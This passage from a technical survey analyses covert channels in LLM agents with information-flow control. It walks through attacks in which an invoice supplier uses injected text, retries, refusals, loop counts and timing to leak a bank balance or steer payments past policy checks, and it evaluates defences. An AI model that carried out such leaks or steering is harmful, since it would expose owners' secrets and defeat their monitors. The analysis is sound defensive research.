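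The proof doesn't carry over directly to agents, because it covers only programs with no visible output before they end. Birgisson and Sabelfeld note that in an interactive program, any public action after a loop that might run forever on secret data leaks something, which makes the one-bit guarantee hard to keep. An agent's secrets also change, so repeating the same test of the bank balance can reveal a new bit each time the balance changes.

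### When the attacker can choose the next threshold

To halve the range with each threshold, the attacker has to see one result before choosing the next threshold. An agent that automatically processes every incoming invoice allows this, since the supplier can send an invoice, check the server log and send another. If the agent runs only once a month, the balance will probably have changed between runs, so the earlier results no longer apply. The method also fails if the planning model writes the comparison into the program with a limit taken from the owner's request, because the supplier can make the program run again but can't change the limit.

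Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to adapt each test to the result of the last. They could send ten invoices together and use each to test a different binary digit of the balance, if the agent handles each invoice in a separate program so that one failure doesn't stop the others. Birgisson and Sabelfeld describe the same method for a program that runs one thread per bit and leaks the whole secret in a single run.

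The count of ten assumes that the quarantined model always obeys. If it obeyed 8.5% of the time, the highest success rate in the public competition described earlier, the supplier would need 34 runs without a failure to bring the chance of missing a balance above the threshold below 5%. At the lowest rate, 0.5%, the supplier would need 598 runs. A search with ten thresholds could require hundreds or thousands of invoices, which somebody would probably notice.

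But those rates may understate how often this attack would succeed. The competitors were trying to cause a harmful tool call, whereas the supplier only needs an oddly formatted answer from a model that has no tools. A model trained to refuse harmful actions may not refuse to give one.

### The retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter

A retry loop in the agent's own software can repeat a one-bit leak. Garby and colleagues criticize CaMeL on this basis, because its retry loop sits outside the part that tracks labels and nothing limits how often the loop can repeat the leak. They would accept a single leaked bit, which most systems tolerate, but "an adaptive driver" could run the same program repeatedly and collect the whole secret. In their argument, the bit is whether the policy check blocked the attempt, but a failed conversion would also leak a bit.

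The criticism is correct, but it overstates what the simplest program would leak. A retry loop starts again only after a failure. Suppose the agent downloads the invoice from the supplier's server at the start of each attempt, which lets the supplier count the attempts and change the threshold every time. The supplier gets another try if the balance is above the threshold, because the program fails, but otherwise the loop ends. Five attempts have only six possible outcomes, since the program can succeed on any one of them or on none. These outcomes divide the 1,024 possible balances into six ranges of about 170 each. Finding the exact balance could take 1,023 attempts, the same as brute force.

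A slightly longer program removes this limit. Suppose the program fetches the payment page and then converts a second answer, which also depends on the supplier's text. The supplier can make this second conversion fail every time. An attempt then fails before the fetch if the balance is above the threshold and after the fetch if it isn't. The loop starts again either way, and the server log shows which failure occurred. Five attempts now reveal five bits, enough to narrow the balance to one of 32 ranges.

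More generally, suppose the loop allows $R$ attempts and each program makes up to $v$ visible requests after it has used the secret. Each attempt can stop after any number of requests from 0 to $v$, so the points at which the attempts stop reveal at most

$$R \log_2(v+1) \text{ bits.}$$

A cap on retries therefore limits how much one task can leak, but not how much of a secret can leak in total, because the next invoice starts a new loop. Garby and colleagues' example of a retry loop in their own language stops after five rounds. With that cap and a program that can fail before or after the fetch, the supplier could find the exact balance with two invoices, compared with ten if there were no retries. To limit the total leak, the software would have to count failures across tasks for as long as the secret stayed the same, and a run of innocent errors could then lock the owner out.

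The calculation also assumes that the planning model keeps making the same mistake. After one failed conversion, it might write a program that can handle words, or stop passing the balance to the quarantined model, and either change would end this attack. A defence against planted error text could make both changes less likely, because if the software hides the reason for the failure, the planning model has less information for fixing the program and may write the same call again.

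Garby and colleagues found that putting the retry loop inside the tracked part of the system would make the policy check refuse many legitimate actions, because once an attempt has read untrusted data, the taint carries over to the next attempt and eventually to the final program. Their own agent avoids this by practising on made-up data until its program works, and only then using the real accounts. By their account, CaMeL starts each new attempt with clean labels and censors error messages to reduce the risk, but has no formal guarantee. They base this criticism on CaMeL's design and did not measure an attack, so it doesn't show how many bits a real planning model would leak.

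### Forcing a failure to change the plan

Clean labels after a failure also threaten integrity. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier the usual 500, less any credit shown on this month's invoice. The first program has the quarantined model read the credit, converts it to a number and subtracts it from 500. The result is untrusted because it depends on the invoice, so a cautious policy would ask the owner to confirm the payment.

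But if the supplier writes the credit in a form that won't convert, the program fails before it pays. The retry loop passes the planning model only the fact that the line failed. The model might refer the problem to the owner, but it might also write a program that leaves out the credit and pays 500. The amount and recipient in that program both come from the owner's request, so the interpreter labels them as trusted and the policy check allows the payment. The supplier has avoided both the credit and the confirmation, even though none of the supplier's words reached the planning model.

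This violates noninterference for integrity. Two invoices that differ only in how they write the credit lead to different payments, and one of those payments is labeled fully trusted even though the supplier caused it.

The supplier controls whether the first program completes, but not what the second one does. With five attempts, the supplier can choose which of up to five programs succeeds, or make all of them fail. That is less than three bits of influence, but the harm depends on what the programs do, and a single retry was enough to avoid the credit. A cap on retries therefore protects less against steering than against leaks.

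A failure after a payment can be worse. If the program pays the supplier and then fails while reading a receipt the supplier wrote, the next program may pay again. Garby and colleagues mention the risk of such accidental repetition when a program gets stuck during a live run. The software can reduce this risk by recording completed calls and refusing to repeat them without the owner's approval.

In the experiments by Jha and colleagues described earlier, simulated faults alone often pushed agents into risky actions. This makes it plausible that an attacker could steer an agent by forcing failures. But the attacker needs the agent to make one particular choice, and the experiments don't show how often a forced failure would produce that choice.

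The simplest defence is to have no retry loop. *SPA* calls its planning model once per request, and a failure at any stage ends the request without sending anything back for revision. An attacker can still stop a program but can't cause the system to write a different one. The one-bit leak remains, because the supplier can see that an expected request never arrived.

It is hard to say how much less useful an agent is without retries. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, *SPA* completed 53% of tasks without its label checks and 29% with them when no attack was present. Neither version had retries, so the difference measures the effect of the checks, not the number of tasks that a second attempt would have completed. The owner would also take over some of the retrying, since they can rephrase a failed request and start again. The owner at least knows about the credit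 and may notice if the new plan leaves it out.

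## Policy refusals as a source of information

A program can also fail because the interpreter's policy check refuses a call. The retry loop then reports the refusal to the planning model, much as it reports a failed conversion, and an outsider who was expecting a message gets nothing. The refusal prevents the call from disclosing protected information, but the refusal itself can reveal other information.

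### How a refusal comes to depend on a secret

Many refusals reveal nothing. If a program puts the bank balance in an email to the supplier, the check refuses the email whether the balance is 15,000 or 40,000. The check depends only on the label, which is the same for every balance, so anyone who has read the program can predict the refusal.

This changes when the label depends on the path that the program takes. Suppose the planning model writes:

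```
text = "We have received your invoice."
if balance < 20000:
    text = "We have received your invoice. Payment may take longer."
send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body=text)
```

If the balance is 15,000, the program enters the branch, `text` takes on the balance's label, and the check refuses the message. If the balance is 40,000, the program skips the branch, `text` stays public, and the supplier gets the message. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL behaves this way, raising a variable's label only on the branch taken. The supplier and the planning model can both observe whether the check refused the message, and so learn whether the balance is below 20,000. A retry loop can repeat the leak.

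A check can also consult private data directly. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for tool calls whose rules can look up group directories and running totals of spending. If the owner of the small firm has limited payments to 50,000 a month and the check refuses an invoice for 10,000, more than 40,000 has already gone out that month. A supplier who sends invoices of different sizes could narrow the figure further. Quota errors can leak information in a similar way.

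The reason given for a refusal may reveal more than the refusal itself. Some systems return "permission denied" when a file exists but is off limits, and "file not found" when it doesn't exist. Whoever sees the message learns whether the file exists, without seeing its contents. The file's existence may itself be secret, for example if the file is named after a company that the owner is planning to buy.

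Language models also leak secrets through their refusals. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), researchers told models to keep a code secret, then asked them to repeat lists of short strings. Some models repeated everything except the string that matched part of the code, and others refused the whole list. Either response lets an attacker distinguish a real fragment of the code from a random string.

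A model may quote a secret while refusing to disclose it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 52 leaks of a protected value in 895 adversarial trials, 27 of them in refusals that quoted the value. An interpreter that uses fixed wording for refusals avoids this, but one that lets a model write the explanation, or copies the rejected value into it, may leak the secret.

### Tracking the influence of a refusal

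*Causality Laundering*, published in April 2026, gives a formal definition of an attack that exploits refusals. The attack has four conditions:

- the enforcement layer denies an action;
- a later action has an effect that someone can observe, such as sending data to an outsider;
- no data passed from the denied action to the later one through tool results;
- the later action would have been different if the denied action had not occurred, or if the agent had not seen the denial.

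In the main example, a planted instruction makes the agent try to read the file where Linux stores password hashes. The monitor denies the read, and the agent then emails the attacker that the file exists. An attacker could also have the agent probe many files and send the pattern of denials, or encode the result with a harmless tool such as a calculator before sending it.

These examples assume an ordinary agent, in which one model reads both the attacker's text and the denial. A planning model that never reads untrusted data can't receive the attacker's instruction to probe, so the attacker has to rely on a refusal that the program happens to produce, like the one that depends on the balance.

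The proposed defence, called ARM, keeps a graph of the agent's session. Its nodes are tool calls, the data they returned, individual fields of that data, and denied actions. Ordinary edges link each call to the data it used and the data it returned. A denied action returns no data, so ordinary edges can't link it to later events. ARM therefore adds a "counterfactual edge" from each denied action to the next tool call. Before a call runs, ARM searches the graph and blocks the call if any path leading to it contains a counterfactual edge.

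The evaluation ran three hand-built attacks against two versions of the monitor that differed only in how they tracked the origin of data. The version with the graph blocked all three, and the simpler version blocked none. Only one attack involves a refusal. The other two test whether the monitor can follow untrusted data through an intermediate tool and whether it can distinguish trusted from untrusted fields in one record. The simpler version is also a deliberately minimal baseline that only checks whether a value appeared in the session's history.

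The prototype also has 45 unit tests, and a complete check took less than a millisecond in each scenario. Neither the tests nor the scenarios used a language model. The results show that the code works as designed, but they don't measure how often real agents leak information through refusals or how much legitimate work the monitor would block.

ARM denies the read because the path matches a list of sensitive paths, so the refusal reveals only that the path is on that list. ARM checks the list before the request reaches the file system and would deny the read in the same way if the file didn't exist. The agent might still tell the attacker that the file exists, but this would be a guess.

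ARM can't observe the model's reasoning, so it uses timing as a proxy for influence and links a denial only to the next call. *Causality Laundering* acknowledges that this can block an unrelated call that comes next, and can miss a leak that happens later or passes through several steps.

The published algorithm also has a problem after ARM blocks that next call. If the block counts as a new denial, ARM will block every later call too, and the agent can do nothing. If it doesn't count, the attacker can have the agent make one throwaway call after the denial and then send the email.

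A more basic problem is that blocking the email can itself leak information. Suppose the refusal does depend on whether a file exists, and the planted instruction tells the agent to send the same bland email after the probe, whatever the result. If the file exists, the system denies the read and ARM blocks the email. If it doesn't, the read fails and the email arrives. The attacker can therefore learn whether the file exists by checking the inbox.

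### The case for giving a reason

Making refusals less informative limits what they can leak, but people and agents both need some explanation to recover from a refusal. Kapadia and Sampemane (2004) examined this trade-off for human users in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*. Good feedback makes a system easier to use, especially when permission depends on circumstances such as the time of day, but it can also disclose the security policy.

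*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect agents. In this system, a language model describes every proposed tool call using five attributes, such as whether the call's arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. After a denial, the agent receives a reason or a suggested next step in place of the tool's result.

A test of this feedback's value used 70 attack cases in which the policy had denied something. Each case ran under three conditions: full feedback, a generic notice that the system had denied the call, and no message. The agent used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with downloadable weights.

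| Feedback | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a denial | At least two denials, among runs with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Generic | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| None | 50.0% | 2.86% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

Full feedback did best or tied for best on every measure, which makes sense because an agent that knows which argument was wrong can correct it instead of trying again blindly. But the differences are small. The agent completed 42 tasks with full feedback and 35 with none, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The recovery rates also cover different sets of runs, because a case that produced a denial once didn't always produce one again. The percentages imply that only 40 of the generic runs and 43 of the silent runs contained a denial.

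Recovery was slightly worse with the generic notice than with no notice. So if feedback does help, the benefit probably comes from the reason given for the refusal, not from knowing that a refusal occurred.

The 2.86% attack success rate under silence is two cases out of 70, too few to show that silence is dangerous. Those two may not have been real successes. In the main evaluation with the same model, the benchmark's checker flagged six successes against MetaPermit, but in all six the attacker's text appeared only in reasoning where the model rejected it. Ma and colleagues don't report checking these two cases in a similar way.

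The experiment measured whether agents obeyed planted instructions. Nobody tried to learn a secret from the refusals, so the 0% result for full feedback doesn't mean that full feedback leaked nothing.

The same system would also give such an attacker a noisy signal, because a language model supplies the attributes. When Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 authorization queries 20 times, only 42% of the queries got the same verdict in all 20 runs. But on average, 90% of the verdicts on a query matched the most common one, so an attacker who could repeat a query could remove much of the noise.

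Full feedback can also carry the attacker's words. MetaPermit's message may name the argument that the user's request doesn't support, such as a recipient substituted by an attacker. This adds little risk in the tested system, where the agent has already read the attacker's text. In a design that keeps untrusted data away from the planning model, the defence's own message would reopen the error-text channel.

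Kravchenko and colleagues go further and have each refusal list every way the policy allows the agent to proceed. The agent might complete a missing prerequisite, ask an authority to approve that exact call, pass the data through an approved filter, or do the risky reading in a separate branch whose context the system later discards. On their benchmark of 20 office scenarios, with 200 runs per condition, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with this help and 35% without it, and no attack succeeded in either condition.

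This effect is much larger than the one in the MetaPermit experiment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the message. The researchers also removed the tool that carries out the recovery plans, so the agent lost both the information about the routes and the ability to use most of them. They had also designed the benchmark to exercise these mechanisms. Still, the result suggests that an agent with strict label checks needs some way to recover from refusals, and that providing one needn't let more attacks through.

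Kravchenko and colleagues don't analyse what the lists reveal, and they put covert channels from a malicious model out of scope. Some lists would clearly reveal whether a step has happened. A missing prerequisite shows that a step hasn't happened yet, and a refusal under a rule that allows an action only once shows that the action already has.

In one of their scenarios, an agent has to write to a bank customer about a support case and also file an internal report on the customer's suspicious transactions without the customer finding out. If the check refuses an email because it draws on the investigation, that reason is useful to the bank's staff, but the customer must never see it.

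### When a refusal is harmless

Database researchers studied this problem long before agents existed. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example by Kobbi Nissim. A program called an auditor refuses any query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a value in the database. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest of them, and the auditor refuses.

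The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer wouldn't show which of the three was the largest, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The refusal therefore reveals the entire database, because all three numbers must be 5.

The refusal leaks information because the auditor bases it on the actual numbers. Shmatikov describes a "simulatable" auditor that avoids this leak because anyone could reproduce its decisions from the past queries and answers alone. After revealing that three numbers sum to 15, it would refuse to give the largest, whatever the numbers were, because they might all be 5, and the answer would then reveal all three.

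The same condition works for an agent interpreter. Let $s$ be the complete state of the system, including its secrets. Let $V(s)$ be everything that a particular recipient may already see, and $R(s)$ everything that the recipient observes of the check, including whether it refuses and in what words. The refusal is harmless to that recipient exactly when, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$V(s) = V(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(s) = R(s')$$

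A refusal teaches the recipient nothing if they could have computed it from data they are already allowed to see. Otherwise, two states that look the same to the recipient lead to different observations, so the observation lets them rule out at least one of those states.

The condition has to hold separately for everyone who can observe the outcome. The owner is allowed to know how much the firm has spent this month, so the interpreter can safely tell the owner that a payment would exceed the limit. The supplier is not allowed to know this, but can learn something about it just from not being paid. Leaving the message blank doesn't prevent this, because the absence of a payment is part of $R(s)$.

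Refusals that reach the planning model need the strictest rules, because the interpreter treats whatever that model writes as public and trusted. Such a refusal must be computable from public data alone, or a secret could influence the next program. It must also be computable from trusted data alone, or an attacker could provoke a refusal to change the plan.

Some of the earlier examples are easy to repair. A system can give the same reply for forbidden and missing files if the recipient isn't entitled to know which files exist. ARM's list of sensitive paths already meets this condition for anyone who may see the list.

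The message whose wording depends on the balance is harder to handle. To make its refusal harmless, the interpreter has to refuse it at 40,000 as well as at 15,000, although at 40,000 the text is just an acknowledgement. But the interpreter can then explain the refusal in full, naming the line, the variable and the rule, since the planning model could have worked these out from its own program and the policy. The model can use the explanation to write a message that doesn't depend on the balance.

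## Loop counts and branches not taken

A policy check examines one action at a time. If a program makes 700 requests and each one is harmless, the check allows all of them, and whoever receives the requests can count them.

### How much a count can carry

Suppose the supplier accepts payment in instalments of 1,000 and wants a separate form for each. The owner asks the agent to prepare as many forms as the firm can afford, and the planning model writes:

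```
balance = get_bank_balance()        # in thousands
for i in range(balance):
    form = fetch(FORM_PAGE)
    save_for_owner(form)
```

`FORM_PAGE` is a public address from the owner's request. Every request to it is identical and contains nothing secret, but the supplier runs the server, so it doesn't have to plant an instruction to learn the balance. If the balance is 700,000, the server's log shows 700 requests.

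If the balance can be any whole number of thousands from 0 to 1,000, the count has 1,001 possible values and carries up to $\log_2 1001 \approx 9.97$ bits. One run reveals the whole balance, whereas the method using the malformed value described earlier needed ten runs. This leak violates even termination-insensitive noninterference, because every run finishes and different balances produce different logs.

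Like the brute-force search described earlier, a count is an inefficient way to send a large secret. Branching inside the loop can take far fewer requests. A program that loops over the balance's ten binary digits and fetches one of two pages for each leaks as much with ten requests as the instalment program does with up to 1,000. Plain counts matter most for small secrets, such as how many people a firm employs or how many of its customers are behind on their bills.

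A loop can leak even when its length is public. Say the invoice has 50 lines of 20,000 each, and the program subtracts each line from the balance before it fetches the form:

```
remaining = balance
for line in range(50):
    remaining = subtract_or_fail(remaining, 20)
    form = fetch(FORM_PAGE)
```

`subtract_or_fail` raises an exception when the money runs out. With a balance of 700, the program fetches 35 forms and fails on the 36th line. The log can show 0 to 50 requests, so there are 51 possible outcomes, or about 5.7 bits. From the number of requests, the supplier can work out the balance to within 20,000. An interpreter that checks only `for line in range(50)` does not detect this leak, because that line contains nothing secret.

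Catching the exception can leak more information. Programs that process many items often skip a bad one and continue. If each item has its own page, and the secret can make any item fail independently of the others, the log shows which pages the program skipped. With 50 items, that allows $2^{50}$ patterns, or 50 bits. If all the items share one page and the log shows only a total, there are still only 51 possible outcomes.

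### When the attacker sets the length

An attacker can also use a loop to influence what the agent does, without learning any secret. Suppose the owner tells the agent to pay a supplier 20 for each delivery on the monthly statement. The quarantined model extracts the list of deliveries, and the program makes one payment per entry. If the supplier made five deliveries but lists 500, the program pays 10,000 instead of 100.

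The supplier didn't choose the operation, the recipient or the amount of any payment. Control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute to CaMeL, still holds because the program contains only the payment call that the planning model wrote. A policy that checks only the labels of the recipient and the amount allows all 500 payments.

A long list can turn one reminder into hundreds of messages to the same person. It can also be expensive. If a program passes every row of a spreadsheet to the quarantined model at a cent per call, a sheet with 100,000 rows costs 1,000 dollars. Costa and colleagues note that an attacker may aim to raise operating costs, for example by making the agent take extra turns or use expensive tools unnecessarily.

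The number of bits is a poor measure of this kind of harm, since one bit is enough to choose between 5 payments and 500. A limit on the total amount paid, like the running totals in Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor, protects the owner more directly.

### Labelling what happens inside the loop

The usual remedy treats a loop as a repeated branch. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) uses a small formal language in which the body of a loop runs under a program-counter label that includes the label of the loop's condition. In a Python `for` loop, the data that sets the number of repetitions takes the place of the condition.

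In the instalment program, the fetch then carries the balance's label, and the check blocks it because the supplier is not allowed to know the balance. In the delivery program, the untrusted list makes each payment untrusted, so the check blocks the payment or prompts the owner to confirm it. In the 50-line loop, the interpreter also has to raise the program-counter label after `subtract_or_fail`, because an operation that can fail acts as a branch.

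This remedy has a gap. The interpreter labels what the program does inside the loop, but if the loop runs zero times, there is nothing to label:

```
has_money = False
for i in range(balance):
    has_money = True
if not has_money:
    send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body="Please wait.")
```

At a balance of 700, the loop sets `has_money` to true and gives it a secret label, and the program skips the message. At a balance of zero, the loop body never runs, so `has_money` keeps its public label and the check allows the message. The supplier therefore receives the message only if the account is empty. The check refuses nothing in either run, so neither run shows any sign of a problem.

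### The untaken-branch program

CaMeL's habit of raising a variable's label only on the branch taken leaves the same gap. Garby and colleagues demonstrate it with a program whose idea they trace to Fenton (1974) and to Denning (1976), who rewrote Fenton's example as conventional code. Adapted to the invoice example, with the balance in thousands, it looks like this:

```
1   tmp  = True
2   rich = True
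3   if balance > 20:
4       tmp = False
5   if tmp:
6       rich = False
7   if rich:
8       send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body="Above 20,000.")
```

| Lines | Balance of 40 | Balance of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `tmp` and `rich` are true and public | `tmp` and `rich` are true and public |
| 3–4 | line 4 runs: `tmp` becomes false and secret | line 4 doesn't run: `tmp` stays true and public |
| 5–6 | line 6 doesn't run: `rich` stays true and public | line 6 runs: `rich` becomes false and stays public |
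| 7–8 | the check allows the message | the program sends nothing |

At a balance of 40, the interpreter detects that line 5 depends on a secret, but it has nothing to label because the program skips line 6. At a balance of 15, line 6 runs, but `tmp` is still public, so the interpreter does not label `rich` secret. In both runs `rich` ends up public, and anyone who reads it can learn whether the balance is above 20,000.

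The `has_money` program shows that one skipped assignment is enough for a leak. *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* explains that an observer can tell a public 0 from a secret 1 without being able to read the 1. The extra variable `tmp` makes the leak more useful because `rich` is public either way. The program could add an `else` that sends "Below 20,000.", and the check would allow that too. The program could also repeat the process for each binary digit of the balance and put all ten results in a single message with a public label.

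A planning model that never reads untrusted data is unlikely to write the version with `tmp` unless an attacker first influences it, perhaps through error text. But ordinary programs often set a default value and then change it in a branch, as `has_money` does. Garby and colleagues show the flaw with a constructed example and don't measure how often planning models write code that triggers it.

### No sensitive upgrade

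The standard fix is a rule called "no sensitive upgrade". *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022), a tutorial on these techniques, credits it to Austin and Flanagan (2009), while Bichhawat and colleagues credit Zdancewic. Under the rule, a program may change a variable $x$ only if

$$\mathrm{label}(\text{program counter}) \sqsubseteq \mathrm{label}(x)$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no more restrictive than". If a secret decided that the current line should run, the line can change only variables that are already secret. Otherwise the interpreter stops the program.

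At a balance of 40, the untaken-branch program stops at line 4 because `tmp` is public and the program-counter label is secret. At a balance of 15, it skips line 4 and finishes. The supplier receives no message in either case.

Like any other failure, the stop can still leak a bit if the program makes a public request after line 8. But the rule prevents the version that copies ten digits from sending the whole balance in one message, because that version stops at the first digit that makes line 4 run. Even if the program makes a visible request after each digit, it can stop or finish at only 11 places, which limits the leak to about 3.5 bits.

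An agent's conversation with a language model is another kind of memory that needs this rule. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells a model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that x is true, and finally asks for the value of x. Their interpreter stops the program before it can add the secret-dependent message, because the conversation is public up to that point. If the interpreter instead made the conversation secret when that message arrived, the conversation would stay public in runs where the secret was false, and the model's answer would reveal the secret.

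### Why the rule stops harmless programs

The interpreter applies the rule before it knows whether the program will ever use the changed variable. Bichhawat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short abstract program, which in the invoice setting might look like this:

```
note = ""
if balance < 20:
    note = "Check the account before Friday."
if report_due:
    send_message(to=OWNER, body=note)
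else:
    send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body="We have received your invoice.")
```

On a day when no report is due, the program never uses `note`, and the supplier should get the same acknowledgement whatever the balance is. But if the balance is 15, the rule stops the program when it tries to change `note`, while if the balance is 40, the acknowledgement goes out. The rule has therefore introduced a leak into a program that had none on that day, because a missing acknowledgement now suggests a low balance.

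Austin and Flanagan later proposed a more lenient rule, called permissive upgrade. It lets the program change `note` but marks the variable as "partially leaked", meaning it is secret in this run but might be public in another. The interpreter stops the program only at a later use of the variable, for example in an `if`. The program above now finishes on a day with no report, and the untaken-branch program stops at line 5 instead of line 4.

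Austin and Flanagan worked this out for labels with two levels, public and secret, and suggested an extension to combinations of such labels. Bichhawat and colleagues extended it to any system of labels. Agents need more than two levels, because their labels often list who may read each value.

Another solution is to make the label the same in every run. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) uses automatically inserted "upgrade statements", which mark a variable as secret before the branch, whether or not the program takes it. If `note` has the balance's label from the start, the program runs to the end at any balance. It can also put `note` in the owner's report, because the owner may know the balance.

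Upgrading both `tmp` and `rich` also fixes the untaken-branch program. At a balance of 40, the check now refuses the message on line 8, and at 15 the program never tries to send it, so the supplier gets no message either way. The refusal still needs careful handling because it occurs only at the higher balance.

An agent interpreter receives the planning model's whole program before running any of it, so it can often list the variables that a branch might change. Listing them is harder when the branch calls a function that modifies a shared list or record. Bichhawat and colleagues point out that JavaScript is especially hard to analyse in advance because its programs can build new code while they run. A restricted form of Python can omit this feature.

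### Why FIDES ignores control flow

FIDES doesn't try to close these channels. Its confidentiality guarantee, explicit secrecy, compares what the same steps would do to different data. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps that a run took, starting from the data $d_1$. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every $d_2$,

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

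With a balance of 700, the instalment program makes 700 requests. If those 700 steps ran with a balance of 300, they would leave the same 700 log entries, so the program satisfies the definition. The definition does not account for the program making only 300 requests when the balance is 300.

Costa and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. As described earlier, they argue that full noninterference would forbid too many visible actions. They also maintain that explicit secrecy, together with rules about which actions are allowed, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

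The objection to noninterference applies more to FIDES than to an interpreter that runs whole programs. The planning model in FIDES requests one tool call at a time. Once the model has read the balance, every later decision might depend on it, and nobody can tell from outside which ones do. An interpreter that has the whole program can determine where the dependence ends. If an acknowledgement comes after an `if` that tests the balance, and neither branch can fail, the program sends it in both cases, so the message can stay public.

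Some evidence suggests that full tracking need not severely limit what an agent can do. Garby and colleagues built an agent that tracks control flow. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 32 for CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. But the comparison covers only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the agent's programs could relabel untrusted data as trusted when a task required it.

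FIDES catches some leaks that explicit secrecy would allow. It hides a secret in a variable, and if the planning model opens the variable, FIDES raises the label of the whole conversation. Any address the model then writes carries that label, so the confidentiality rule refuses a request to the supplier's server. However, Costa and colleagues' rule checks only the arguments of a call. A tool with no arguments, such as one that refreshes a fixed public page, would pass however many times the model called it. A call that takes its address from a variable with a public label would also pass.

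The choice affects developers as well as theorists, because Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature (Microsoft, 2026).

### An exception for values with few possibilities

FIDES can also force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no or one item from a list, and record that format in the label. A policy can then make an exception and accept an untrusted yes or no in a sensitive action, because the answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence. A choice among $n$ options gives at most $\log_2 n$ bits. An unrestricted string has no such limit, so the policy can keep rejecting it.

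The limit applies to each value, but a loop can use many values. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's statement one line at a time and asks the quarantined model after each payment whether there is another delivery. Every answer is a single bit and passes the policy. The supplier still gets 500 payments by getting the model to answer yes 499 times after the first payment. To prevent this, the policy would have to limit the number of such answers or the total amount paid.

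Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a given run can't tell whether a value that passed through the hatch was an intended exception or a leak. They also note that Costa and colleagues kept the hatch closed in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues designed a language in which the program must mark each endorsement explicitly. In their example, an agent classifies an email and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program maps the model's answer to a small set of tags before endorsing the result, so an attacker can change which tag appears but can't write the subject line. A reviewer can at least find every endorsement by searching the program, but the limit still applies to each endorsement separately.

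### Caps and padding

An interpreter that doesn't track control flow can still limit how many times a loop runs, and some restricted languages allow only loops with a known maximum. A cap of $M$ leaves $M+1$ possible counts, so the count can leak at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 10 reduces this maximum only from 9.97 bits to 3.46.

The average leak can be far below the maximum. If every balance from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely and the instalment program stops after ten requests, the log nearly always shows ten, and the supplier learns about 0.11 bits on average. But the supplier can do much better by controlling what the loop counts. Suppose the program prepares one form for each instalment that the firm can afford after paying a deposit, and the invoice sets both figures. With a balance of 700 and a cap of ten, three invoices are enough:

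1. With no deposit and instalments of 91, the program requests seven forms, so the balance is between 637 and 727.
2. With a deposit of 637 and instalments of 9, it again requests seven, so the balance is between 700 and 708.
3. With a deposit of 700 and instalments of 1, it requests none, so the balance is exactly 700.

Padding hides the count completely by making the program do the same visible work every time:

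```
for i in range(1000):
    form = fetch(FORM_PAGE)
    if i < balance:
        save_for_owner(form)
```

The server always receives 1,000 requests. The fetch is outside the `if`, so even an interpreter with strict program-counter labels allows it, and only saving a form depends on the balance. A failed save must not stop the loop, or the exception would again reveal part of the count. Saving also must not lengthen the gap between requests by an amount the supplier can measure.

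The price is wasted work. If every balance is equally likely, half of the requests are unnecessary on average. The program makes all 1,000 even if the account is empty. A compromise is to round the count up to the next power of two, with a maximum of 1,000, which leaves 12 possible counts and never doubles the work:

| Method | Possible counts | Most it can reveal | Requests at a balance of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
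| exact count | 1,001 | 9.97 bits | 40 |
| cap of 100 | 101 | 6.66 bits | 40 |
| cap of 10 | 11 | 3.46 bits | 10, with 30 forms missing |
| round up to a power of two | 12 | 3.58 bits | 64 |
| pad to 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 1,000 |

A capped or rounded count still depends on the balance, so an interpreter with strict labels would refuse the requests unless the owner's policy allowed that much to leak.

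In this example, every request returns the same page, so the program can pad much more efficiently by fetching the page once before the loop and making copies. The server then receives one request at any balance. This doesn't work when each repetition has to affect the outside world. A program can't hide the number of payments by making extra ones, and somebody has to receive any dummy emails it sends to hide how many people are on a list.

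## Running time, step limits and storage limits

Padding can hide how many requests a program makes, but the recipient still sees when they arrive. If the program does more work for one balance than for another, the time between requests can reveal the difference, even when every run makes the same requests in the same order.

### Two observers with a clock

Suppose the planning model writes this program, with the balance in thousands:

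```
page = fetch(PRICE_PAGE)
if balance < 20:
    plan = quarantined_model("Which of these bills can wait?", bills)
    save_for_owner(plan)
form = fetch(PAYMENT_PAGE)
```

Both pages are on the supplier's server. If the model call takes four seconds and everything else takes 0.2 seconds, the gap between the two requests in the server log is 4.2 seconds when the balance is 15 and 0.2 seconds when it is 40. If neither branch can fail, the second fetch happens at any balance, so even an interpreter with strict program-counter labels allows it. The program satisfies noninterference if an observer sees only the content and order of requests, but not if the observer also sees their times.

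One possible observer is the program itself. If it could read a clock before and after the `if`, it could send the difference between the readings to the supplier in a message. Neither reading contains a copy of the balance, so the difference would have a public label. The obvious remedy is to remove the clock function.

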